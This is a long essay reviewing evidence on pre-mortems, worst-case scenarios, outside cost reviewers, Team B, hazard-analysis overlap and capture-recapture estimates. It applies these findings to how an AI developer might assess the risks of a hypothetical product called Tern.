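*People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000) reports five experiments testing whether people who are asked for a worst case then take it into account.

In the first study, 78 students each chose an assignment due within three weeks and described how they would complete it. The researchers asked some to imagine everything going as well as it could, others to imagine everything going as badly as it could, and the rest to describe what would realistically happen. The realistic accounts closely resembled the best cases and included an average of half a problem each, compared with almost six in the worst cases.

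The students who wrote a worst case said they would finish most of a day late if it came true. When the researchers asked when they would actually finish, they said 1.4 days early. Those who had written a best case said 1.5 days early and the realistic group said 1.1, but these differences were small enough to be chance. On average, the students finished almost exactly at the deadline. A fifth of them missed it, though none had predicted they would.

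These students may have had good reason to disregard their worst cases, which both they and independent raters considered implausible. Newby-Clark and colleagues therefore tried milder versions in a second experiment. They asked 107 students to describe how they would do an assignment, then to imagine that it had not happened that way and write another account, and then to do so once more. The students' final predictions followed the first account and ignored the other two, although the third was more accurate on average. Among those whose finishing dates the researchers could obtain, the average final prediction was 1.8 days before the deadline, while the third account implied 0.9 days and the actual average was 1.0.

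In a third experiment, students who wrote the worst case before the best case were no more cautious than students who wrote the best case first or wrote nothing. This ruled out the possibility that people simply stick with whatever they wrote first.

The last two experiments include outsiders. About five weeks before Canada's tax deadline of 30 April, 98 students wrote scenarios about completing their own tax returns. The researchers told half of them to write an optimistic scenario, in which they posted the return on 2 April, and the other half to write a pessimistic one, in which they posted it on the last day. Within each half, some students had to make the story plausible and others had to make it implausible. To stop the students from guessing the purpose and adjusting their answers, the researchers said the study was about detecting exaggeration.

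Each student then predicted when the return would actually be ready. Predictions were earlier after a plausible optimistic story than after an implausible one (19 days before the deadline, against 12). With pessimistic stories, plausibility made no clear difference. Predictions averaged 14 days before the deadline when the story was plausible and 16 when it was implausible, a difference that could be chance. Implausibility therefore doesn't explain why the students ignored bad scenarios, since they ignored even those they had written to be likely.

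In the fifth experiment, 98 new students each read one of these scenarios and predicted when its author would finish. They gave the pessimistic ones considerable weight, predicting on average that the author would finish 6.41 days before the deadline, compared with 21.55 days after reading an optimistic one. The researchers learned the actual completion dates for 54 of the authors, so the predictions about those authors can be checked.

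| Days before the deadline | Observers who read an optimistic scenario | Observers who read a pessimistic scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 20.37 | 6.06 |
| When the authors finished | 10.89 | 13.39 |
| Error | 9.48 days too early | 7.33 days too late |

Across both groups, the observers predicted an average of 13.2 days, closer to the actual 12.1 than the 15.5 days the scenario writers predicted for themselves. The observers' average bias was low only because half of them read a cheerful scenario and half a gloomy one, so their errors offset each other. Each half was wrong by a week or more, in the direction of the scenario it had read. The scenarios contained no useful information about timing. If anything, people who wrote gloomy ones finished slightly sooner. An observer who ignored the scenario and guessed the middle of the range would have been more accurate.

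The observers were swayed by the story even though they had seen the instructions and knew that an experimenter had ordered the author to write one in which everything went badly.

There are several reasons not to apply this directly to AI reviewers. The tasks were small, had fixed deadlines and involved one person each, and Newby-Clark and colleagues warn that groups may behave differently. The observers knew less than the people who wrote the scenarios, who could think of things they had left out, although the steps of a tax return are well known. The observers also only read the scenarios and did not write them. Newby-Clark and colleagues think this, if anything, makes the contrast more impressive, since people usually find their own scenarios more relevant than other people's. A professional reviewer would also normally have more than a single page of information.

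Even so, an outside reviewer often starts with a document the developer wrote. If readers tend to accept whatever account they are given, their reaction to a reassuring risk report or an alarming leak is little evidence of how risky the system is. This is another reason for outsiders to list their own risk pathways first, as Barrett and colleagues recommend.

The project team has the opposite problem. It can produce a worst case on request and then leave its forecast unchanged. Newby-Clark and colleagues suspect that people do this because they want to succeed and think they can overcome the obstacles, for example by borrowing a friend's computer when their own breaks. They note that in earlier research, people who imagined an unwelcome result in a presidential election or a job search did change their forecasts, perhaps because they had less control over the outcome. If control explains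 the difference, Tern's engineers will dismiss a story about a bug of their own, which they expect to catch, more readily than one about a customer who gives Tern the wrong password.

The experiments tested only whether imagining failure changes a forecast or a finishing date. In Klein's pre-mortem, the team also revises its plan, and later experiments have tested the pre-mortem more directly.

### Outsiders who care

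How detached people are from a project depends partly on their feelings, and outsiders can also hope it goes well. When people learn about risks to themselves, they are known to revise their beliefs if the news is better than they expected and tend to neglect it if it is worse. *Concern for Others Leads to Vicarious Optimism*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, reports the same pattern when people learned about unpleasant events that might happen to friends, and even to strangers. The pattern was stronger in people who were more generous towards strangers, and it grew when the researchers increased participants' concern for strangers.

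A reviewer who spends three weeks with Tern's engineers and hears how hard they have worked may start to hope on their behalf. This is a guess, since the experiments dealt with misfortunes befalling people, not flaws in products. The same might happen to a reviewer who cares more about Tern's customers than its engineers, even though such a person sounds like the ideal safety critic. If concern makes people optimistic, that reviewer may be slow to accept evidence that the customers are likely to lose their data.

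### Norway's outside cost reviewers

Governments have used outsiders to check project forecasts for long enough to compare those checks with what happened. After a series of public works scandals in the 1980s and 1990s, Norway has since 2000 required external consultants to review every large state project before Parliament votes on funding. The threshold was originally 500 million kroner (about €60 million). The Ministry of Finance, which does not run road projects itself, chooses the consultants by competition, and nobody who has already worked on a project may review it. The ministry now has a framework agreement with seven groups of firms, according to *The quality assurance scheme*, a page from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

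The consultants read the agency's plans, work out how uncertain the cost is and make their own estimate. The agency and the consultants each give a P50, the cost the project has an even chance of not exceeding, and a P85, the cost it has an 85% chance of not exceeding. Parliament normally approves a budget slightly below P85, and the agency has to aim for roughly P50 so that it isn't tempted to spend the reserve.

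Odeck, Welde and Volden (2015), in *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns*, compared 18 large road projects from before the reform with 22 from after it. The average project cost 13% more than its estimate before the reform and 11% less after it. The share of projects that exceeded their estimates fell from 13 of 18 to 6 of 22.

The reform may not explain all of the improvement, because projects weren't randomly assigned to review and the auditor general had been pressing the road sector to control its costs. But small and medium-sized projects, which the scheme didn't cover, went on exceeding their estimates by about as much as before. Large projects below the threshold did improve, and Odeck and colleagues think the agency's better habits had spread to them.

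They are less impressed by the accuracy of the new estimates. The average went from 13% too low to 11% too high, and they conclude that the road authorities had begun to inflate their figures to avoid an overrun. On this reading, the prospect of an outside review made the insiders more pessimistic but hardly more accurate.

That conclusion is harsher than the data justify. Odeck and colleagues compared final costs with the P85 figure, and an accurate P85 figure should be higher than the final cost in about 85% of projects. Costs exceeded it in 27% of projects rather than about 15%, so by that standard the authorities were still slightly too optimistic. With only 22 projects, though, the gap between six overruns and the expected three or four could easily be luck.

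Odeck and colleagues had expected the road authorities, as insiders, to estimate costs more accurately than outside consultants because they had built far more roads. Instead, final costs came in 11% below the authorities' estimates and only 3% below the consultants'. The outsiders' estimates were therefore both more accurate and less pessimistic.

Odeck and colleagues conclude that the consultants did better, based on a difference that would arise by chance about 7% of the time. An average error near zero is good in a P50 estimate. But if the comparison used P85 figures, as the rest of the analysis does, it suggests that projects would have exceeded the consultants' figures much more often than 15% of the time. The road evidence shows that outsiders need not be more pessimistic than insiders, but it can't settle which group judged the risk more accurately.

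A more recent and larger study, *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* (2022), found that about a quarter of 96 reviewed government projects went over budget. It credits the combination of better estimating methods and outside scrutiny. Norway uses both, so it is hard to say how much either would achieve alone.

*Evaluation of Probabilistic Project Cost Estimates* (2021) examined 69 large Norwegian government projects and found that their P50 estimates were accurate and unbiased, with reasonably well-calibrated ranges around them. But the width of a range did not indicate which projects were riskier, so the estimates were good for setting a national budget but poor for choosing which project to watch.

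An AI developer needs reviewers who can tell riskier releases from safer ones more than it needs well-calibrated reviewers. If a reviewer gives every planned release a 2% chance of a serious incident, and one in fifty releases has one, the reviewer is well calibrated, but the estimates don't help a manager decide whether to delay Tern or another product.

Norwegian reviewers seem more pessimistic about defence projects than they did about road projects. The defence research institute FFI's *External quality assurance of defence investment projects*, which covers reviews from 2019 to 2025, found that outside reviewers consistently rated uncertainty higher than the projects did. FFI calls this a more conservative approach. The finding doesn't show that the reviewers were right, which would require a comparison with final costs. The reviewers also complained that many projects had goals too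 vague to check, which makes it harder for teams to learn that they were too optimistic.

Another reason to be careful about copying Norway is that AI developers and road agencies have different incentives. A road agency that inflates its estimate gets a budget with more slack, so when outsiders started checking its figures, raising them was an easy way to look prudent. An AI developer gains nothing comparable from inflating its estimate of danger, so the same kind of review could raise its figures far less, or lead it to argue with the reviewers instead.

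### Team B

In the mid-1970s, critics of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) believed that its yearly estimates had been underrating Soviet nuclear forces. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then the agency's director, agreed to an experiment in which panels of outside experts, known as Team B, would study the same secret evidence as the agency's analysts and reach their own conclusions. The best-known panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet strategic aims. It concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, and that the CIA had missed this by assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans.

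Several of the panel's more specific judgements later proved much too alarming. It thought the Soviet Union might build 500 of its new Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real number was less than half that. It also found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a working method of detecting submarines other than by sound, yet it suggested that the navy might already have deployed one in secret. This reasoning counts both finding a weapon and failing to find it as signs of danger, so the evidence can't prove the analyst wrong.

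A 1989 CIA review found that the agency's own forecasts from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s had also overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces, so Team B had argued for raising estimates that were already too high.

The agency's critics had a reasonable starting point, since in the 1960s it had underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. They saw a hopeful bias in that record and corrected for it, much as Buehler's observers did with the students, but at about the time the agency began to overestimate instead.

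This was partly due to how the panel's members were chosen, not only to their being outsiders. According to the panel's own report, the organisers deliberately picked people known to take a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. That choice settled the panel's conclusion in advance. Norway's finance ministry, by contrast, chooses its consultants by competition and can check their figures once a road is finished. Nobody could check estimates of Soviet intentions that way in 1976, and a developer that hires well-known pessimists or optimists to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe will be in much the same position.

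## What the pre-mortem experiments show, and whose plans they tested

An hour of a project team's time costs a developer far less than three weeks of an outside reviewer's. If asking Tern's engineers to imagine that its launch has failed is enough to make them see their plan as an outsider would, the developer has much less need for outside reviewers.

Klein designed the pre-mortem for teams examining their own plans. But in about half of the experiments on it, people examined a plan somebody else had written, so they were more like outside reviewers using Klein's procedure. Results from these experiments may not apply to teams defending their own plans.

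### The 30% claim

People who recommend pre-mortems often say that imagining a failure makes a team 30% better at identifying its causes. The figure comes from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, in which people gave reasons for a future event. Those who imagined that the event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons than those who considered that it might occur.

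In his 2007 article, Klein wrote that this way of thinking improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. But Mitchell and her colleagues only counted the reasons. They did not assess how good the reasons were, according to *The premortem*, an online review of the evidence, so their experiment does not support the word "correctly".

The number of reasons people list doesn't show how useful the list is. Suppose Tern's engineers would think of ten reasons if a manager asked what might go wrong, and thirteen if the manager told them the launch had failed. If the same fix would prevent the three extra failures and one already on the list, the longer list covers no more than the shorter one. But if one of the three is the shared administrator password, it may matter more than the other twelve together.

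People who manage real hazards have also made this mistake. In 2017 EFCOG, a group of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, recommended pre-mortems to its members. Its *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* repeats the claim that assuming failure increases the ability to identify risks "by up to 30%".

### Experiments with somebody else's plan

Klein helped run a fuller test, reported in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010). In it, 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak under five conditions, which included doing a pre-mortem, critiquing the plan, listing its pros and cons, and listing only its cons.

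Students who did a pre-mortem, imagining that the plan had already failed, lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed pros and cons or only cons. The cons-only group is the most useful comparison because those students also looked only for flaws. The larger drop in the pre-mortem group suggests that treating the failure as certain makes a difference, and Veinott and colleagues credit both this and the focus on reasons for failure.

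The students then proposed solutions, and confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group. This may have happened because the solutions were good, or because writing down any solution made the students feel that they had dealt with the problem.

In a smaller experiment, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, used a plan that students might really have received. They showed 53 students an email from their university's IT department about a possible security breach, which gave everyone five days to change their password or lose network access. One group imagined that the plan had failed completely, another imagined that it had succeeded completely, and both gave reasons. A control group did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the pre-mortem group than in the other two, and only the pre-mortem group differed from the control group. Students' ratings of how well they understood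 the plan showed a similar pattern, though that could be chance.

Keysor and colleagues also had 43 students do a pre-mortem on the same email, either alone or in a group. They expected groups to lose more confidence, partly because the 2010 study had found that group pre-mortems worked better than critiques or lists of pros and cons, but they found no significant difference. (The reported test statistic, 0.85, doesn't match the p-value of 0.772, which would go with 0.085, but neither number would indicate a real difference.) With so few students, only a large difference was likely to show up. The result offers some support for individual pre-mortems when a developer can't get everyone into one room, but it doesn't establish that the meeting is unnecessary.

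None of these experiments tested whether the students had identified anything that would really go wrong. Gallop tested this in a dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. The dissertation uses "black swan" to mean a risk that is unprecedented, hard to predict and potentially catastrophic. Gallop randomly assigned participants to teams of four to six and trained each team in either the pre-mortem or ordinary brainstorming. Each team then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to upgrade a torpedo. The torpedo exploded only on contact, and the upgrade would add a fuse that set it off near its target.

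The researchers had taken the scenario from a real project, so they knew which black swans its planners had missed. A panel of senior faculty checked whether each team had named them. The panel also scored every risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method had produced it, and a risk had to score above 70 on both to count as good. According to *The premortem*, teams using the pre-mortem found more good risks, made more effective changes to the plan and were better at identifying the black swans.

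Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring coverage, and its result favours the pre-mortem. But with four to six people per team, there were only about 17 to 25 teams, all working on one scenario, and a single project can't have had many black swans. The methods probably also differed in more than the imagined failure. Klein has people write alone before anyone speaks, whereas brainstorming groups usually talk from the start. Keysor and colleagues cite an analysis of many earlier studies which found that brainstorming groups come up with fewer unique ideas than people working alone, so some of the pre-mortem's advantage may have come from having people write alone first.

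The researchers' explanation is that the pre-mortem counteracts "deliberate ignorance" and helps people with different views to express them. But nobody on these teams had designed the torpedo or would have to work with the person who did, so fear of speaking up probably affected them less than it would affect Tern's engineers. A real project team might therefore gain more from the method than these teams did, or it might gain less if people who have spent a year on a plan can't bring themselves to imagine it failing.

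This experiment does not show that outsiders produce better pre-mortems than project teams. People who had never worked on the torpedo foresaw dangers that its planners had missed, but the planners were never told that their project had failed and given 45 minutes to explain why. The brainstorming teams were also outsiders, and they did worse than the pre-mortem teams.

### Experiments with people's own plans

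*Premortem light* (2016), a report from Michigan Technological University, describes a test of the method of the same name, a shorter pre-mortem for teams with little time. The participants were 48 members of the university's ROTC, which trains students to become US military officers. Small teams worked through six unfamiliar challenges on an outdoor course. Each team used the short pre-mortem for three of them and its normal way of checking a plan for the other three.

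Teams that used the pre-mortem made better plans, got stuck on one idea less often and committed fewer errors, without taking longer to finish. In a later report on 52 cadets, the researchers again found fewer fouls and less fixation, with no change in planning or execution time.

This is good evidence that a team can improve its own plan. The cadets had to carry out their plans, so the researchers could count mistakes instead of asking how confident anyone felt. Because every team used both methods, the results can't be due to stronger teams using the pre-mortem.

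However, the field test involved little of the attachment that is supposed to make outsiders necessary. The cadets' plans were only minutes old, and a cadet who admitted that the rope was in the wrong place only had to move it. Tern's engineers have spent a year getting used to the administrator password and have told their families the launch date, which raising the problem may delay.

Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, studied people with a more personal stake. Across three studies and a pilot, 2,345 participants predicted the results of basketball playoffs or fantasy football, set themselves a health goal, or estimated how many anagrams they would solve. Participants could earn money for a good result in every study except the one on health goals.

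After making a prediction or setting a goal, some participants imagined a bad outcome and listed at least two reasons for it. Others imagined a good outcome (the researchers call this a "preparade"), imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did nothing. Participants could also try to improve their results, for instance by doing research or changing a prediction.

The pre-mortem reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. But it led people to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, rather than on their own skill or effort. It didn't affect whether they took action.

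Luck is a good explanation for a wrong prediction about basketball but a poor one for failing to solve an anagram. Outside causes can also be worth listing. If Tern's engineers write that a careless customer will give Tern the wrong password, they can limit what Tern does with it. But they may list the customer, the cloud provider and the weather and leave out their own decision to skip a test, which an outside reviewer would have no reason to omit.

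A colleague might also point out their mistakes. Participants in these studies explained their own results and had no teammates to contradict them. In Klein's version, everyone reads out a reason in turn, so the engineer who wanted the test can mention it. The evidence from Gandhi and colleagues is therefore stronger against private pre-mortems than against team meetings. Their finding about action is harder to dismiss. Newby-Clark and colleagues had found that students who imagined a worst case did not change their forecasts, whereas Gandhi's participants became less confident but were no more likely to do anything about it.

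### The record at a nuclear site

The longest record of project teams using the method comes from Savannah River, a US Department of Energy nuclear site, where managers tried a pre-mortem soon after reading Klein's 2007 article. EFCOG analysed 39 of the sessions held there over almost eight years. The teams identified 1,232 risks in total, between 11 and 60 per session. Each session took about three hours, which is longer than Klein's meeting, but that includes time to agree on a response to every risk, not just the two or three most worrying ones.

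Staff later reviewed each stage of the site's projects, such as design or testing, using checklists to look for risks that the pre-mortem had missed. Of the 425 risks that ended up on the project teams' official registers, 313 (74%) came from the pre-mortem and 112 from the later reviews.

The registers list what people expected to go wrong, not what did, so the 74% doesn't measure how many actual problems the pre-mortem foresaw. The pre-mortem also always came first, so it got credit for every obvious risk, including those the checklists would have caught an hour later. If the site had reversed the order, the checklists might have been credited with the 74%. The contractors say other methods identify a fraction as many risks in the same time, but they give no figures for a comparison group.

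The 26% may be more informative. About a fifth of the risks from the pre-mortems were in the two most serious categories, and the contractors found roughly similar proportions among the risks that came up later. That would mean the later reviews added around twenty serious risks that the project teams had missed in their pre-mortems. The contractors suggest that the later reviews found new risks because the teams knew more about their projects by then and because the checklists made them look in specific places. Neither explanation requires an outside reviewer. A developer that holds a pre-mortem before training Tern and never repeats it would presumably miss risks for the same reasons.

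However, the contractors suggest adding a "wild card" to the team, a person with broad experience and no direct connection to the project who usually challenges the status quo. They don't report whether sessions with a wild card found more problems.

### Pre-mortem or worst case?

The Michigan Tech researchers also compared the pre-mortem with the worst-case scenario method. In one experiment, 72 members of university organisations used one of the two methods to evaluate their own group's plan for an engineering task. The methods produced similar numbers of solutions and of reasons why the plan might fail. In another experiment, 82 people evaluated a complex plan that was unfamiliar to them, either alone or in groups. The pre-mortem produced more reasons for failure than the worst-case method, and groups came up with more solutions than individuals.

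Together, the results suggest that the pre-mortem's advantage depends on whose plan it is. A possible explanation is that people who helped write a plan already have private worries about it, which either question might bring out. Strangers have to invent reasons for failure, so the wording of the question may matter more to them. If so, Klein's announcement that the plan has failed would be more useful to outside reviewers than to the project teams he designed it for.

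But the experiments don't support that conclusion, because they differed in other ways, any of which could have produced the result. The people evaluating an unfamiliar plan also had a more complex one, and some of them worked in groups.

The published comparison also has a statistical weakness, because finding a clear effect in one experiment and no clear effect in another does not show that the effects differ. In an invented example, the pre-mortem produces 1.0 extra reasons per person for people's own plans and 1.5 for a stranger's, each with a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of 0.7. The first result is 1.4 standard errors from zero, which researchers would normally dismiss as possible chance. The second is 2.1 standard errors from zero, which they would report as a real effect. Yet the difference between the two results is only 0.5, with a standard error of about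 1.0, so there would be no reason to think that the pre-mortem worked better on strangers' plans.

In a better experiment, two teams would write plans for similar projects and then evaluate both plans, with half of each team using the pre-mortem and half the worst-case method. Each plan would then have reviewers from its own team and from outside, so its complexity could not explain the result. If the researchers hid the same few flaws in the materials for each project, they could also check who found them.

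The two methods did lead people to different types of reasons with both kinds of plan. A developer with two hours might therefore do better to run one session of each than two pre-mortems, even if neither method is superior.

### Less confident or more accurate?

The studies with human participants measured very different things, and few of them compared people's lists with anything that actually went wrong.

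| Study | Whose plan | What the researchers measured | Any check against real failures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veinott and colleagues | A stranger's | Confidence | No |
| Keysor and colleagues | A stranger's | Confidence and understanding | No |
| *How to Catch a Black Swan* | A stranger's | Quality of risks and of changes to the plan | Yes, surprises from a past project |
| Michigan Tech, 82 people | A stranger's | Number and type of reasons and solutions | No |
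| Michigan Tech, 72 people | Their own group's | Number and type of reasons and solutions | No |
| *Premortem light* | Their own team's | Plan quality, fixation, errors and time | Partly, errors on the course |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Their own prediction or goal | Confidence, causes blamed and action taken | No |
| EFCOG | Mostly their own project | Number and severity of risks | No |

The experiments most consistently find that pre-mortems lower people's confidence, both in their own predictions and in strangers' plans. This is an improvement only if people were overconfident to begin with. Suppose a pre-mortem lowers a team's confidence in its launches from 90% to 70%. The team is now well calibrated if 70% of its launches succeed, but it has become underconfident if 90% do.

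People's confidence is easier to check on quiz questions than on plans, because quiz questions have right answers. Psychologists have found that people's confidence matches their accuracy better after they list reasons why their chosen answer might be wrong. This is encouraging for the pre-mortem, in which people do much the same thing. But unlike a project team, people answering a quiz have no plan they hope to carry out, so the finding may not apply to teams.

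A project team can therefore use the procedure to become less sure of itself, and the cadets' results suggest that it can fix simple plans too. Outsiders are mainly supposed to add failures that the team would miss, but there is no good evidence on whether they do. Only the torpedo experiment tested something like this against a real project, and all its participants were new to the plan.

### Pre-mortems by language models

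Some of these tests are easier to run on language models, because a researcher can ask the same model for a forecast thousands of times and change only the instructions. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 prompts, including a pre-mortem, with a plain request for a probability. Four models from 2024 answered 100 questions about events at the end of that year, such as whether a company would declare bankruptcy.

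The researchers scored accuracy by the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The models averaged between 0.21 and 0.23. The pre-mortem improved the score by 0.008, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A simpler analysis found an improvement of 0.013, but it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing so many prompts. When they combined the pre-mortem with a similar instruction to imagine different scenarios, the forecasts were very slightly worse than with the plain request.

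Prompts about how often similar events had happened before did a little better. Two of these prompts remained significant after the same correction in the simpler analysis, but not in the main one. This fits the research on the planning fallacy. But the models are two years old, and current ones may respond differently to all of these prompts.

Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested whether models can predict what their own judgements will depend on. For each of 59 college basketball games and 15 other events, a model had to name in advance the factual questions on which its repeated forecasts would disagree. The researchers worded this request in several ways, including as a pre-mortem, then compared the finished forecasts in pairs to find the real disagreements. For one game, the model predicted that free throws might be decisive, but the forecasts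 actually disagreed about how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier game.

The researchers mixed the predicted and real questions together and grouped those that meant roughly the same thing. For the basketball games, only 13% of the groups contained questions from both lists, compared with the 39% expected if the mixture had been split into two lists at random. The predicted questions were therefore mostly about different subjects from the real ones, not just vaguer, even though the model had the same scouting reports that it would use for the forecasts.

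The models were also hardly better at predicting the disagreements in their own forecasts than in another model's, so being the author gave almost no extra insight, at least for these models. Reber and colleagues point out that they mostly tested small models and gave every question equal weight, so a model might still have named the question that mattered most. They also compared the lists with what the forecasts disagreed about, not with why a team won or lost.

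Other researchers have used imagined failure to improve how models behave. In *InvThink*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) had models list the ways a reply could do harm, work out the consequences and then write a reply that avoided those harms. They tested this on harmful requests in medicine, law and finance, with other models rating the replies from 1 (harmless) to 5. For Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, the average rating fell from 3.1 to 2.0, compared with 2.4 when the researchers only told it to be safe. The improvement is large, but the ratings covered the replies and not the lists, so a model could have done well by becoming more cautious in general without foreseeing the particular harm.

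The strongest result is for models that check their own plans. *SIMMER* (2026) tests this in a simulated world, where a program can count how often each plan fails. It compares having the model criticise and revise its plan with having it first simulate how the plan could go wrong. Plain self-criticism cut failures by more than 40% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, among the strongest models at the time, but made little difference to weaker models or made their plans worse. Simulating failures helped all six models. For the two strongest, it removed 73–80% of the failures that showed up immediately and 69–72% of the hidden ones, while two mid-tier models avoided only 26% of the hidden ones.

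In this experiment, the model did much better after imagining that its plan had failed than after looking for mistakes, and the researchers counted failures rather than measuring confidence. A model doesn't face a launch date or pressure from a manager, so it may acknowledge problems in its plan more readily than an engineer would. The model reviewed its own work in both methods. Giving the same plans to a different model and counting the failures again would test whether an outsider catches more.

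## Whether different reviewers find different failures

Researchers asked two separate groups to analyse the same medical process, and the groups' lists of possible failures had surprisingly little in common. Both groups were insiders, so this is not good evidence for bringing in outsiders.

### Two groups in the same clinic

Hospitals have borrowed failure mode and effects analysis from the aerospace and car industries. A team maps a process step by step, lists the ways each step could fail, and scores each failure for how severe it would be, how often it is likely to happen, and how easily someone would notice it.

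*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared a healthcare version of this method with a quicker one, in which a facilitator asks what would happen if each step went wrong. The study took place at a London service that monitors patients taking warfarin, a drug that reduces blood clotting. Five people from the service used each method. The researchers matched the groups, so each had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, and gave both the same facilitators and the same diagram of the clinic's work.

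| | What-if group (2 hours) | Failure-mode group (6 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | 61 | 72 |
| Also on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly on the other list | 11 | 14 |
| Only on this list | 33 | 42 |

(The numbers of shared risks differ because one group sometimes split up a risk that the other had listed as a single item.)

The groups agreed no better on serious risks. The failure-mode group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to pursue. The what-if group fully matched none of them, partly matched five and missed seven, including the risk that somebody would record the wrong dose.

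The difference in methods, or the extra four hours, could explain some of this. But two groups can evidently produce different lists even when they use the same method. In an earlier study that Potts and colleagues describe, two groups used failure mode and effects analysis on the same process. They mapped the process in much the same way, but only a few risks appeared on both lists, and the groups disagreed about how severe those were.

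The overlap also depends on who matches the risks. Two researchers compared the clinic's lists separately and at first agreed only moderately about which risks were the same, so they added the "partly" category. Matching might have been easier with a rule such as counting two risks as one if the same fix would prevent both.

Potts and colleagues advise clinics not to rely on a single method, but 49 of the 62 radiotherapy studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* used only one.

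### Checking the lists against recorded incidents

Low overlap shows that each group missed many risks, but not whether those risks ever caused trouble. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) checked this for two teams at teaching hospitals in the same English health trust. The teams had analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin.

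The trust's records from January 2006 to January 2009 contained 22 relevant incidents. The teams had named the type of failure in 13 of them, or 59%. Seven of the other nine were doses that patients never received, the most commonly reported failure. In the remaining two, the prescription gave the wrong route for the drug. The teams' estimates of how often each failure happened bore little relation to how often staff reported it, although staff presumably don't report every mistake.

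When the teams met in 2009, these incidents had already happened in their own hospitals, so a coverage of 59% is less impressive than it might be for a forecast. The teams could have found the omitted doses by searching the trust's database. An outsider relying on general experience of hospitals might also have thought of omitted doses, but searching the database would have been easier.

Shebl and colleagues also sent the finished analyses to 56 staff who had been invited to join the teams but hadn't taken part. Only three replied, all of them senior doctors. One, an internal independent reviewer, noticed just by reading the list that the teams had left out important failures in checking for allergies and recording the patient's age and weight. Another was content with the list, so it matters which colleague the developer asks.

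### Estimating what both groups missed

Two overlapping lists of failures can be used to estimate roughly how many failures are on neither. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces this method, called capture–recapture, to an 1896 attempt to count the fish migrating into a Danish fjord. A biologist catches some fish, tags them, releases them and later catches some more. If 40% of the second catch have tags, the first catch was probably about 40% of all the fish.

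Suppose Tern's project team lists 20 failures. Outsiders who have not seen that list name 15, and six are on both. The outsiders' list is the second catch. The team had already named six of those 15, or 40%, so its own 20 are probably about 40% of the total:

Estimated total = team's list × outsiders' list ÷ shared failures = 20 × 15 ÷ 6 = 50

Between them, the two lists contain 29 different failures (20 + 15 − 6), so about 21 remain unseen.

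Now suppose the outsiders had read the team's list first, and 12 of their 15 failures were on it. The estimated total falls to 20 × 15 ÷ 12 = 25. The lists contain 23 different failures, so only two seem to be missing. But the estimate fell because the outsiders repeated some of what they read, and Tern is no safer than before. The same problem would arise if they had read an internal review, as METR had when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report.

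The calculation therefore assumes that the groups work independently. It also assumes that they examine the same version of Tern and consider the same range of failures, and that somebody can tell when two entries describe the same failure. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) states a further assumption, that every item is equally likely to be caught.

That last assumption is almost certainly false for failures, since some are much easier to think of than others. Say Tern has 20 obvious failures and 80 obscure ones, and each group independently names 16 of the obvious ones and four of the obscure ones. About 13 failures will be on both lists, nearly all of them obvious. The formula gives a total of 20 × 20 ÷ 13, or about 31, although the true total is 100. The developer would think it had missed about four failures when it had actually missed 73.

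The estimate can also be too high. If the engineers look mainly for bugs and the outsiders mainly for careless customers, they may find only one failure in common, which raises the estimate to 300. Even without this problem, small numbers make the estimate unreliable. Two more shared failures in the original example would have given an estimate of about 38, and two fewer would have given 75. Software engineers use the same method to decide whether to keep inspecting a document for defects, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) says suitable estimates need at least four inspectors. Webster and Kemp add that the usual formulas often underestimate the total.

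A developer should therefore give more weight to low overlap between two groups' lists of failures than to high overlap, because low overlap shows that each group missed the failures only the other found. High overlap could mean that the lists are nearly complete or that both groups stopped after naming the obvious failures.

### Failures outside the diagram

Potts and colleagues used capture–recapture to estimate that their clinic had about 190 risks, counting each partial match as half a match. The two groups together had named about 110 different risks, which would leave about 80 that neither group had named.

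The researchers could identify some of the missing risks because they had records of earlier investigations, staff interviews and meetings of the clinic's governance board. The investigations had found that communication with other health services, particularly family doctors, was a key problem, but both groups' lists largely omitted it. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the clinic takes blood samples. The failure-mode group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but left the subject out of its results because it didn't fit the structure of the exercise.

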